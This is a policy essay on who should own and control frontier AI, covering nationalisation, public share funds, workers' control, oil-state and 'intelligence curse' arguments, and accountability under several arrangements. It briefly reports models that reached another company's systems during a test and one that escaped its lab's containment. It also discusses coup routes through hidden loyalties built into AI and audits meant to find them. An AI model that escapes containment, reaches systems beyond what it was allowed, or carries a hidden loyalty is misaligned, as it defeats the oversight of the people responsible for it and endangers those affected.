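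The New Republic describes a software engineer who now writes instructions for one AI agent, has a second agent test the code and then reviews the result. It argues that such workers cannot form unions because their jobs vanish before they come to see themselves as a class. If that is right, waiting for the labour movement to take control of AI is unlikely to work.

This objection would apply whoever runs the state, but it is weaker against a state that changes the rules of work. Blake wants the gains from AI to be used for a much shorter working week with no loss of pay. If AI raises a worker's hourly output by 25 percent, she can produce in 32 hours what used to take 40, and her employer can pay the same weekly wage without raising the cost of each product. A law could require this, but she would depend on that law to keep her pay, because her employer would need her knowledge less than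 before.

Case thinks AI will eventually hurt the owners as well. In Marx's theory, only human labour creates value, so companies that replace workers with machines undermine the source of their own profits. Most economists reject that theory, but if it is right, the Sanders fund would own half of a shrinking business.

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov takes a less hostile view in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. He argues that today's chatbots carry the priorities of the companies that made them. Their conversational style, for example, was a product decision meant to encourage certain kinds of use and attachment. A public owner that kept the design would keep those priorities too. He concludes that socialists should build AI differently, and that a democratic state could help them do so.

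### Who would decide whether to train a larger model?

Suppose the US government has nationalised one leading laboratory, and its engineers want to train a model several times larger than the last. The new model would probably help medical researchers. It would also replace more office workers and find more flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use. A Chinese company is planning a model of similar size.

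Private owners would probably keep building larger models. Rikap sees ever larger models as strategic for the companies because few others can afford them, and she doubts that founders will ever slow down on their own. Anthropic's founders did slow down in November, but only by about six weeks. Sanders's commission would have the votes to resist, but refusing could cost the public money. Perticone pointed out in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI* that Sanders also has a bill to halt the building of AI data centres, which would reduce the value of the shares his fund would hold. Sanders seemed stumped when Perticone asked how the two proposals fitted together. They are compatible if he cares more about slowing AI than about the fund's payments, but he has promised voters both.

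A workers' council at the laboratory would probably vote to train the model, because its members would enjoy the work and depend on it for their jobs. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. So workers outside the laboratory would need votes too. Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism* suggests a reason to include them, which is that AI absorbs what human workers do and is therefore the fruit of their labour. But on that basis nearly everyone who has ever worked online would qualify, and delegates from thousands of workplaces would have to judge safety tests that few of them understood.

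Workers' control looks more practical once a model exists. Nurses know whether a program that plans their shifts works well, and their council could refuse to use it. If enough workplaces refused, the lab would have less reason to train the next model. But refusing would not protect a hospital from a hacker who used the model.

Sector boards would bring outsiders in earlier. Morozov describes a scheme by the social theorist Aaron Benanav in which democratically run Investment Boards would distribute all the money for investment, and companies could not reinvest their own profits. Councils of workers, consumers, community representatives and experts would coordinate each industry. A public statistical system, the Data Matrix, would show them what resources each choice would require. If a training run drew 200 megawatts for 100 days, for example, the system could show that it would use as much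 electricity as about 45,000 American homes use in a year. The board could then compare the model with other uses of the power.

The boards could weigh electricity, money and perhaps lost jobs in this way. The chance that the model helps someone attack a hospital is much harder to put into the Data Matrix, because nobody can measure it well before training. Morozov's deeper objection is that people work out what they value in a technology by using it. Talking to chatbots became part of daily life without anyone voting for it, and a board that set its criteria beforehand would have to guess what people would come to value.

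Morozov would support many experiments with real resources, including some run by cities, cooperatives and political movements. A city could run an open model trained on public documents for its schools, clinics and housing offices, under rules that residents set. He would judge each project by whether it gave people new abilities. Such projects are a good way to find better uses for small models, which a city can change or abandon if they disappoint. But Morozov imagines them alongside the corporate giants, which would still decide whether to train large models. Learning by use is also a dangerous way to find out what damage a model can do to hospital computers. Many cooperatives have also hollowed out their democratic structures, as Jacobin's *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires* (2026) concedes while arguing for socialist ones.

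One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that the public set AI's rules through deliberation. An assembly of citizens chosen by lot could hear from engineers, office workers and hospitals, then set a general rule, such as barring any larger model until outsiders have tested the last one. This would address the July article's concern for the people affected better than a vote of the laboratory's staff would. But it would still leave out foreigners, and someone would have to decide how to weigh an office worker's job against a patient's treatment.

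Any of these bodies could refuse to train the model, but the Chinese company could still train one. Rikap and Case are right that only an international decision would bind both. Rikap wants new public institutions that are independent of companies and the whims of individual governments. To stop a training run, however, such an institution would need power over data centres in the United States and China, which at present only those two governments could give it.

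## Why governments answer to citizens, and how AI could weaken the reasons

At present only governments have the legal power to stop a company from training a model, so people who want that power used need officials to listen to them. The usual explanation is that officials listen because voters can dismiss ministers and courts can overrule them. Many historians and political scientists think a government's need for its people matters as much as these legal checks. A ruler who needs people's taxes, work and military service has to bargain with them, and some of what they win becomes law. If AI could supply the money, work and military force instead, people would have less to bargain with.

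### What rulers need from people

Charles I of England ruled without Parliament from 1629 until 1640, when he had to summon it because he could no longer pay for an army to fight the Scots. Its members used their control over taxes to demand limits on his power. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that the cost of war repeatedly pushed European rulers into such bargains. Military service could have a similar effect. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30.

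In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start partly from Tilly's work. They distinguish the influence people exert on purpose, for example by voting, from the influence they have because the state cannot function without them. They suspect that the second kind matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. Even a dictator needs clerks and police officers, who can refuse an order or carry it out slowly. Factory work may have added to this influence. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) cite researchers who argue that a large manufacturing workforce makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which makes democracy more likely.

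However, people can use a state's need for them only if they can organise to withhold what it wants. The Soviet Union needed workers and soldiers as badly as any state, but it crushed them when they asked for free elections.

Governments also sometimes answer to people they have little need of. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and do no military service, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. This is good evidence that voting gives people influence of its own. But these governments still need the pensioners' children, and no democracy has yet reached the point where it needs almost none of its citizens.

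### Oil and democracy

Oil states come closest to that condition. A government that sells oil can pay its police and officials without taxing anyone's wages. Political scientists call a country that depends mainly on such income a rentier state.

The first major statistical test was Ross (2001), *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, which used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences, and the pattern held outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but non-mineral commodities did not. Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments may use oil money to keep taxes low and hand out favours, or to pay for stronger security forces. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social and cultural changes, such as better education,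 that tend to lead to democracy.

One difficulty is that Ross measured oil exports as a share of the economy. A country that exports $10 billion of oil has a share of 50 percent if its economy is $20 billion, but only 5 percent if its economy is $200 billion. If a dictator has ruined the country's other industries, his rule caused the high share, and the oil may not explain his rule at all.

Later researchers tried to avoid this problem, and several found a much weaker link between oil and authoritarian rule. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used oil income per person and found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and reported in 2011 that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely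 more on oil and minerals. Treisman, in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, found that where the oil industry is already established, even large increases in income have only a minor effect on the political system.

Some countries fit the theory badly. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers, became democracies at the end of the last century. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning argues that where wealth is very unequal, the rich fear that voters will tax them heavily. Oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to back a coup. AI would probably not have this effect, because the government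 would have to collect the money from some of the richest people in the country.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied to Haber and Menaldo in 2014 that oil's political effect dates only from the 1970s. Before then, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and the money began to help dictators stay in power. In his 2013 survey of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This is narrower than the claim that oil undermines democracy in general, and it has the best support.

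### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the theory of oil states to AI that can do nearly all human work. They think states and companies invest in ordinary people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power. A government that funds schools gets engineers and shopkeepers whose earnings it can tax. If AI does their work better and more cheaply, the schools no longer pay for themselves. Parents might still prefer a human teacher, but the government would have less reason to pay for one.

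They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and it still takes workers to drill it, guard it and keep the accounts. Advanced AI and robots would not run out and could replace those workers. Competition between countries might make matters worse, since a state that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind one that did not.

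By this argument, governments would have less reason to fund schools, but they would still have some. Voters like schools, and a government made rich by AI could easily afford them. Dictators with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither changed its autocrat in that time. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

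Eibl and Hertog think Oman's ruler built a welfare state because he faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats will keep protecting citizens, because AI could help a state detect unrest early and armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. If they are right, people in dictatorships could lose the most.

They also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. Taxes on all companies made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. If taxes on AI companies supplied shares like these, governments would have begun to depend on AI as these countries depend on oil. The United States was far from that point in 2024, when taxes on individuals' incomes and wages supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue.

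### Would the ballot be enough?

Citizens could still vote if the government got its revenue from data centres instead of wages, and a minister who lost an election would still have to leave office. Norway is the best example, since it was a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil and has remained one. Drago and Laine accept this, and cite research finding that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm that oil did elsewhere, but they think few states are as well run as Norway was.

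Norway is only a partial test. Most of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and tax office. Its history shows that a good democracy can manage a great deal of unearned money, but not what would happen to one that no longer needed its people's work or obedience.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive but matter less. Ministers might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, until neither they nor the voters could understand the laws. Police with advanced AI might stop protests before they began. The researchers are also wary of the obvious remedy of taxing AI companies and giving people the money.

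Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year, $70 billion in wages and $30 billion in profits. The government taxes both at 30 percent and spends the resulting $30 billion on public services. AI then triples the country's income, but wages fall to $20 billion and profits rise to $280 billion. At the same tax rate, the government collects $90 billion, spends $30 billion on services as before, and pays the other $60 billion to the workers.

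| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' income after tax and payments | $49 billion | $74 billion |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 70 percent | 7 percent |
| Share of workers' income that comes from the government | 0 percent | 81 percent |

The workers are 50% better off. But the government would lose very little if they went on strike or refused to pay tax, and it could take away four-fifths of their income by stopping the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the payments solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state's goodwill.

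A strong objection is that voters would see this coming. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual human disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment would probably anger voters while governments still needed them, and they might then demand limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any country that held back could lose ground to those that went on. Voters could still win some limits, though this competition would probably keep them weak.

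### Who collects the money

Under a state monopoly, the government would collect the income from AI directly, as Saudi Arabia does from oil, and would need taxpayers least. Drago and Laine oppose a national project mainly because whoever ran it would control both the technology and most of the economy. They compare the promise that such a project would use its power kindly with the Leninist promise that a strong workers' state would later wither away. They also expect an AI-caused disaster to make centralisation popular, so they want governments to prepare defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting old, easily hacked software.

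If a few private firms owned the AI, the government would depend on taxes from a handful of companies instead of from millions of workers. The companies could threaten to build elsewhere. This is Block's investor veto, but workers could no longer counter it by threatening to strike. Oil companies used their position in this way. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mossadegh, whose government had nationalised a British oil company. Ross and Andersen's finding suggests that private ownership may have kept oil money away from dictators before the 1970s, but it did not give voters control.

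The effect of public ownership depends largely on where the dividends go. If they went into the ordinary budget, officials would need taxpayers less. If the fund paid them to citizens and the government then taxed the payments, officials would at least have to ask for the money. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed something like this for Nigeria's oil in 2003. But a government that sends out payments can also cut them, as Alaska's legislature has done. Citizens who held the shares in their own names would be harder to cut off.

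Drago and Laine would rather keep people earning, through AI tools that individuals own and that make them more productive. This would preserve the bargain between governments and citizens without a public fund. But it works only while a person with AI does better than AI alone, and they expect companies to reach a point where human staff slow the system down.

### Coups that need fewer people

Rulers also need people to obey orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Legislators got in anyway and voted within hours to end martial law, and some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag the legislators out.

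Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. They name three routes. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, leaving nobody to refuse. The leaders of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that the army or the government later adopts. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and use it to gain power.

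A single national project would make each route easier. It would supply the AI for the whole army and civil service, so whoever directed it could decide whom all those systems were loyal to. Without rival laboratories, outsiders would find a hidden loyalty harder to detect, and the gap between the AI available to insiders and to everyone else would be wider.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI projects write rules against helping anyone seize power and build those rules into their models. They also want auditors to look for hidden loyalties in the models, and projects to share their most advanced systems with several independent bodies instead of a few insiders. They say governments should state publicly how they may use advanced AI, oversee the projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Several of these safeguards would be worth having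 even if the risk of a coup were tiny, because they would also expose ordinary abuse.

The rule that an AI system should refuse unlawful orders is the hardest to apply. Soldiers must already refuse clearly unlawful orders, but somebody has to decide which orders the AI will treat as unlawful. If the supplier decides, a company gains a veto over the army. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a company that trained its model to refuse to join a coup might also be labelled a supply-chain risk, unless Congress required the refusal.

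The argument weighs heavily against a secretive state monopoly, but it also applies to private firms. A founder who controls a company's votes could also order a hidden loyalty built into its AI, and with five companies there are five chief executives to watch. Only an outside body with legal powers could inspect all of them, and that would give the government more power over the companies. A single project that Congress, the courts and independent auditors could really examine might be safer than five companies that choose their own auditors.

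The important question about public ownership is who appoints the managers. If a fund let one president choose every laboratory's directors, he would have as much influence over the laboratories as a single project would give him. Fund directors who answered to several parties might notice a plot that a board chosen by a founder would miss. Who appoints the managers matters most if AI becomes able to replace most soldiers and officials, and no country has replaced them yet.

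### A state that is too strong or too weak

The other writers worry mainly about a state, or a small group inside it, becoming too powerful. Bullock and colleagues think a state could also become too weak. They draw on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are roughly equal in strength. A state that is too strong oppresses people, and one that is too weak cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights. Acemoglu and Robinson call these conditions the despotic and the absent Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.

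AI could strengthen the state by making laws easier to enforce. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Police usually ignore this at an empty junction, but software leaves a record. If AI watched every street camera, a government could punish every small offence, and it could punish its critics first. Easier enforcement could also make government fairer. The US tax authority has audited many poor claimants automatically because their returns are simple, and Bullock and colleagues think better AI could check the complicated returns of the rich.

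AI could weaken the state if companies, criminals and private groups adopted it faster than government agencies did. They could hide money in structures too complex for officials to follow, or sway elections with fake personas. Bullock and colleagues compare this with digital payments, which helped governments see more of the economy until cryptocurrencies gave people new ways to hide transactions.

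They recommend technology that protects privacy, offices in which human officials oversee AI and answer for its decisions, and small trials of new methods before wider use. They also discuss personal AI agents that could present a citizen's views to the government. Such an agent might help people who have no time to read a bill, but its supplier could bias what it said.

The corridor theory's main weakness is that nobody can say in advance where the corridor begins and ends. If liberty fails, one can always conclude that the state was too strong or too weak. The idea is more useful as a warning that guarding against a state that is too strong can produce one that is too weak, and vice versa.

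On this argument, who should own AI depends on the country. Where a president already controls the police, the courts and the main broadcasters, a state monopoly on AI would remove one of the last checks on him, so independent companies or university-run models would be worth protecting. Where officials cannot inspect a data centre or trace a fraud run by AI, a few powerful companies may be the greater threat. A public laboratory could give such a state its own experts, and for the few most dangerous systems, even a state monopoly might be better than no control.

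A state can also be too strong in one respect and too weak in another. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took two frontier models offline within hours, yet no federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains a far more capable one. Under the corridor argument, the United States needs firmer limits on the government's power to take models offline and a law giving it the power to require permission before such training.

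## Who can be held to account under each arrangement

Officials who can refuse a training run could abuse that power, so someone has to be able to judge how they use it. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane distinguish two views of who should do so. Under delegation, people with power answer to whoever entrusted them with it, while under participation they answer to the people their decisions affect.

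An institution can be accountable to those who gave it power or to those its decisions affect. At the World Bank these are different people. Governments created the Bank, and the biggest contributors control its board, so it is very accountable to those who delegated its power. But a farmer who loses land to a dam the Bank financed has no vote there. National elections usually satisfy both standards, because voters choose the government and also live under its laws. A frontier developer is more like the Bank. Its managers answer to shareholders, and Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm profits at outsiders' expense. Giving affected people a say is also difficult, because it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters'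 cartel.

Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability, which works after a decision, from checks and balances, which require someone else's agreement beforehand. Impeachment is a form of accountability, while a president's veto is a check. The distinction matters for AI because dismissing a manager who published a model's weights does not remove the copies other people have already made.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit sets a stricter standard. He argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere with her at will, even if they never do, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. But a law that restricts her does not make her unfree if she can contest it and help to change it. By this standard, Anthropic's delay in November did little for anyone's freedom, since nobody outside the company could have ordered the delay or can stop the founders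 from cancelling it.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that a large enough group of citizens could always overpower any individual, so on Pettit's view nobody is ever free. This is a serious problem for an all-or-nothing test, but less so for one that only ranks arrangements by how easily those in charge can act unchecked.

The tables below cover three decisions under each of five arrangements, assuming current American law. The state monopoly is a single, partly classified federal project. Voting shareholding is the arrangement proposed in the Sanders bill. The public option is a university laboratory, like the one behind Apertus, that competes with private companies. Private control is the present arrangement. Under workers' control, a laboratory's staff elect its council and can recall members at any time. The entries are judgements, and some depend on details that no law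 has settled.

### Releasing a dangerous model

Suppose a laboratory has a model that finds flaws in hospital software faster than hospitals can repair them, and its managers release it anyway.

| Arrangement | Who must explain | Who judges | Penalty | How soon | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monopoly | Project director, mostly in secret | President; members of Congress with access | Dismissal, budget cuts | A day to a year, once they find out | Hospitals and the public |
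| Voting shareholding | Managers | Public directors, other shareholders, courts | Dismissal, damages | Weeks for dismissal, years for damages | People abroad |
| Public option | The public laboratory's managers | Universities, legislature, courts | Dismissal, loss of grants | Months | Anyone worried about private rivals' models |
| Private control | The company, to investors and some states | Customers, investors, courts | Lost sales, fines, damages | Days for sales, years for damages | Victims who cannot prove which model harmed them |
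| Workers' control | Managers, to staff | Staff, courts | Recall, damages | About a week for recall, years for damages | People outside the laboratory, except in court |

Penalties can be imposed fastest under a state monopoly, but the people who could impose them may not find out what happened. In June 2026, as Just Security noted, the government published neither its order against Anthropic nor its reasons. Outsiders learned of the order because Anthropic announced it. If the government had owned Anthropic, no separate company would have had a reason to disclose the order.

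The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, would help only a little. It exempts properly classified information, and an agency can sometimes refuse even to say whether a record exists. Requests on unclassified subjects also face delays. The law normally gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but in June 2026 the advocacy group Student Defense (2026) sued the Education Department, alleging that it had not answered five requests for records about its use of AI.

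Victims may also have a better chance in court against a company than against the government. Federal law allows suits over some careless acts by officials, but not over decisions that involve a policy judgement, and releasing a model would probably count as such a decision. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a contractor that built the model to precise government specifications could often claim protection too.

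Suing a company is still hard. A hospital would have to show which model the attacker used, and the company would blame the attacker. The victim is easier to identify when the laboratory's own models do the damage. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which several of its models found an unknown flaw during a test and reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. Those models were not on general release, so a rule covering only releases would not have applied.

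A company that sells shares to the public must disclose more about itself. Since its listing in November, Anthropic has had to publish audited accounts and, under the usual American rules, report certain major events within four business days. Investors can sue over misleading statements. But these duties protect investors, so they cover a danger to hospitals only if it could also affect the value of the shares. In 2023 the stock-market regulator added serious cyberattacks to the events that companies must report, but the rule covers only intrusions into a company's own systems, not attacks that others carry out with its model.

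A 2025 California law meant to protect people outside the companies requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported that Anthropic's listing could value the company at about $1.4 trillion, more than a million times that fine. The reports probably matter more than the fines, because they give prosecutors and journalists information to work from.

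### Watching the population

Suppose the president wants AI to search Americans' messages, camera footage and location records for signs of dissent.

| Arrangement | Who must explain | Who judges | Penalty | How soon | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monopoly | Agency heads, in secret | Special court; congressional committees | Order to stop | Years, usually after a leak | The people under surveillance |
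| Voting shareholding | Managers, to directors | Commissioners the president nominated; private shareholders | Directors lose their seats | Weeks to months | Critics of the president |
| Public option | Laboratory's managers | Universities, legislature | Dismissal | Months | People whom agencies watch with private models |
| Private control | The company, if customers find out | Customers, staff, courts | Lost business, damages | Days to years | People who are not customers |
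| Workers' control | Managers, to staff | Staff | Refusal to build, recall | Days | People whom agencies watch with other laboratories' models |

The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records shows how the checks on secret surveillance have worked. The agency began the programme in 2001. From 2006 a special court approved it in secret, normally after hearing only the government's side, and the intelligence committees in Congress knew about it. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Edward Snowden's leaks showed otherwise three months later. An appeals court found the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the next month.

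So officials did have to explain themselves, and there were people who could judge and stop them. But those people approved the programme for years, and most of the public could not object because they did not know about it. Earlier in 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to a related programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was watching them. Nobody prosecuted Clapper. AI would weaken accountability further, because an agency that needs fewer analysts has fewer people who might leak.

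One advantage of private control is that a company can refuse government requests, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But a company can also agree to them, and its customers may be unable to hold it to account. In 2006 customers sued AT&T for helping the government wiretap without warrants. Two years later Congress gave the phone companies immunity, which ended the case.

Workers' control does best on decisions about military and surveillance work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for certain kinds of surveillance and weapons. The staff had no formal power, though, and in 2025 the company dropped the pledge. A staff council with voting power could have kept it. But Palantir took over much of the drone work, so a refusal at one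 laboratory protects people mainly if staff elsewhere refuse too.

The public's voting shares are weaker as a check on surveillance than supporters might expect, because the Sanders bill requires the public's directors to promote public safety, which is also the usual justification for surveillance. Any commissioners from outside the president's party could at least object publicly.

### Refusing to slow down

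Suppose a laboratory starts training a much larger model although most of the public wants it to wait.

| Arrangement | Who must explain | Who judges | Penalty | How soon | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monopoly | President | Congress, voters | Loss of funding, lost election | Up to a year for funding, four for an election | People abroad; everyone, if the project is secret |
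| Voting shareholding | Company directors | The commission, other shareholders | Directors lose their seats | The next shareholders' vote | People who want all the companies to slow together |
| Public option | The public laboratory's managers | Funders | Loss of grants | The next budget | People who want private companies to slow |
| Private control | Founders and directors | Investors; a judge, if someone has a case | Lower share price, court order | Days for the share price, months or years for an order | Most voters |
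| Workers' control | Managers, to staff | Staff, whose jobs may depend on the model | Recall | About a week | Office workers, patients and others it affects |

Accountability is the state monopoly's strongest point. A government project needs money from Congress, and either chamber can refuse to provide it. In March 1971, after a long public argument about cost and noise, Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, even though Britain, France and the Soviet Union were already flying theirs. Stopping private companies takes a new law, which both chambers must pass and the president must usually sign.

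Congress's control over money works only if members know what they are paying for and officials do not find the money elsewhere. The Trump administration acquired shares in companies without a vote in Congress, which gives reason to doubt the second condition. CBS News reports that some House and Senate Democrats asked this year for documents about the stakes in MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals. They worry that the government's shares could influence its decisions on permits and other regulation.

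When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena such documents, but enforcing a subpoena can take years. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, to testify in April 2019, and he did so in June 2021, after a court fight and a change of president. Hearings can embarrass officials within weeks, but a legal penalty for refusing to cooperate may come too late to affect a training run.

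The new majority may also introduce bills that would require independent safety assessments of advanced AI and clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to a Reuters report cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. Three days after the midterm elections, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", so he may well veto anything that slows the companies much.

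Rather than wait for Congress, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of the community, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. The complaint cites incidents in which models attacked government websites, and warnings from the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four.

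Private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission. This is probably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. They cannot win damages under this law, but they can win an order to stop the conduct.

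The nonprofits own no shares in the companies and have no contract with them, but one judge could in theory bind all five companies at once. The Sanders commission could not, because the bill forbids it to coordinate competitors, and a workers' council would govern only its own laboratory. State law generally cannot regulate the federal government without Congress's consent, so it would not reach a federal laboratory.

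The suit is still unlikely to succeed. The judge would have to decide that future models are dangerous enough to ban, define what counts as a new model, and supervise the ban for years, all under a law that legislators wrote to address dishonest business practices. Companies would appeal immediately, and the order would not bind developers in China. A narrower request might have a better chance. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. In October eight states sued OpenAI, seeking a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values.

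After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but a model had also just escaped OpenAI's containment, which was reason enough to pause.

### Whom Americans trust

Polls suggest that Americans want someone outside the companies to control AI but agree much less about who. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while Anthropic's two models were offline. It asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more "to determine whether the model is safe". Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation.

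On disputes in general, 49 percent chose the statement that the government "should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree", 15 percent thought the companies should, and the rest were unsure. The wording did not favour the government, since only the option favouring the companies included a reason, that they understand the technology better. In the same poll, 81 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a system it found to pose a risk.

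Verasight (2026) also tested the Sanders plan. It told half the sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and the other half that "a Senator" had. Support was 64 percent with his name and 69 percent without it. Among Republicans who saw his name, 48 percent were in favour. The question did not mention votes or board seats, so the results are better evidence that people want a share of the money than that they want the government to help run the companies.

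*Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026) reports a poll in which far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. The think tank favours public ownership and commissioned the poll, which surveyed only Democratic voters.

When people talk about "the government", what they mean partly depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February survey, found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Yet Democrats were also more likely to want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 80 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of adults overall thought the government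 had done too little to regulate AI. In an earlier round with 1,330 adults, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 percent wanted the states to.

An Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party would do better. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted companies and government to share responsibility and preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

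These answers are consistent if people want strong public powers but don't want whichever president is in office to hold them. That view would favour independent bodies over both a state monopoly and self-regulation, though none of these polls tested that choice directly.

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers interpreted this as having no opinion, but some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who named an institution, the two kinds of partnership were the most popular choices. People who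 worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

### People abroad

About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States, and none of the five arrangements gives them a vote as residents of other countries. Making American institutions more democratic would not fix this and could make it worse. Grant and Keohane argue that making a government answer to its own citizens can work against everyone else. A president who must please American voters has a reason to restrict foreigners first, and the June order restricted them first. When the Commerce Department began to relax the order, the listed American institutions regained access before the allies did.

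Grant and Keohane found that the only outside pressures powerful states consistently face are criticism from other governments and damage to their reputation. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia refused to treat the invasion of Iraq as legitimate, but the United States invaded anyway. The main exception they gave was the World Trade Organization, where even powerful states had agreed to accept rulings against them. That exception has weakened since 2019, when the organisation's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

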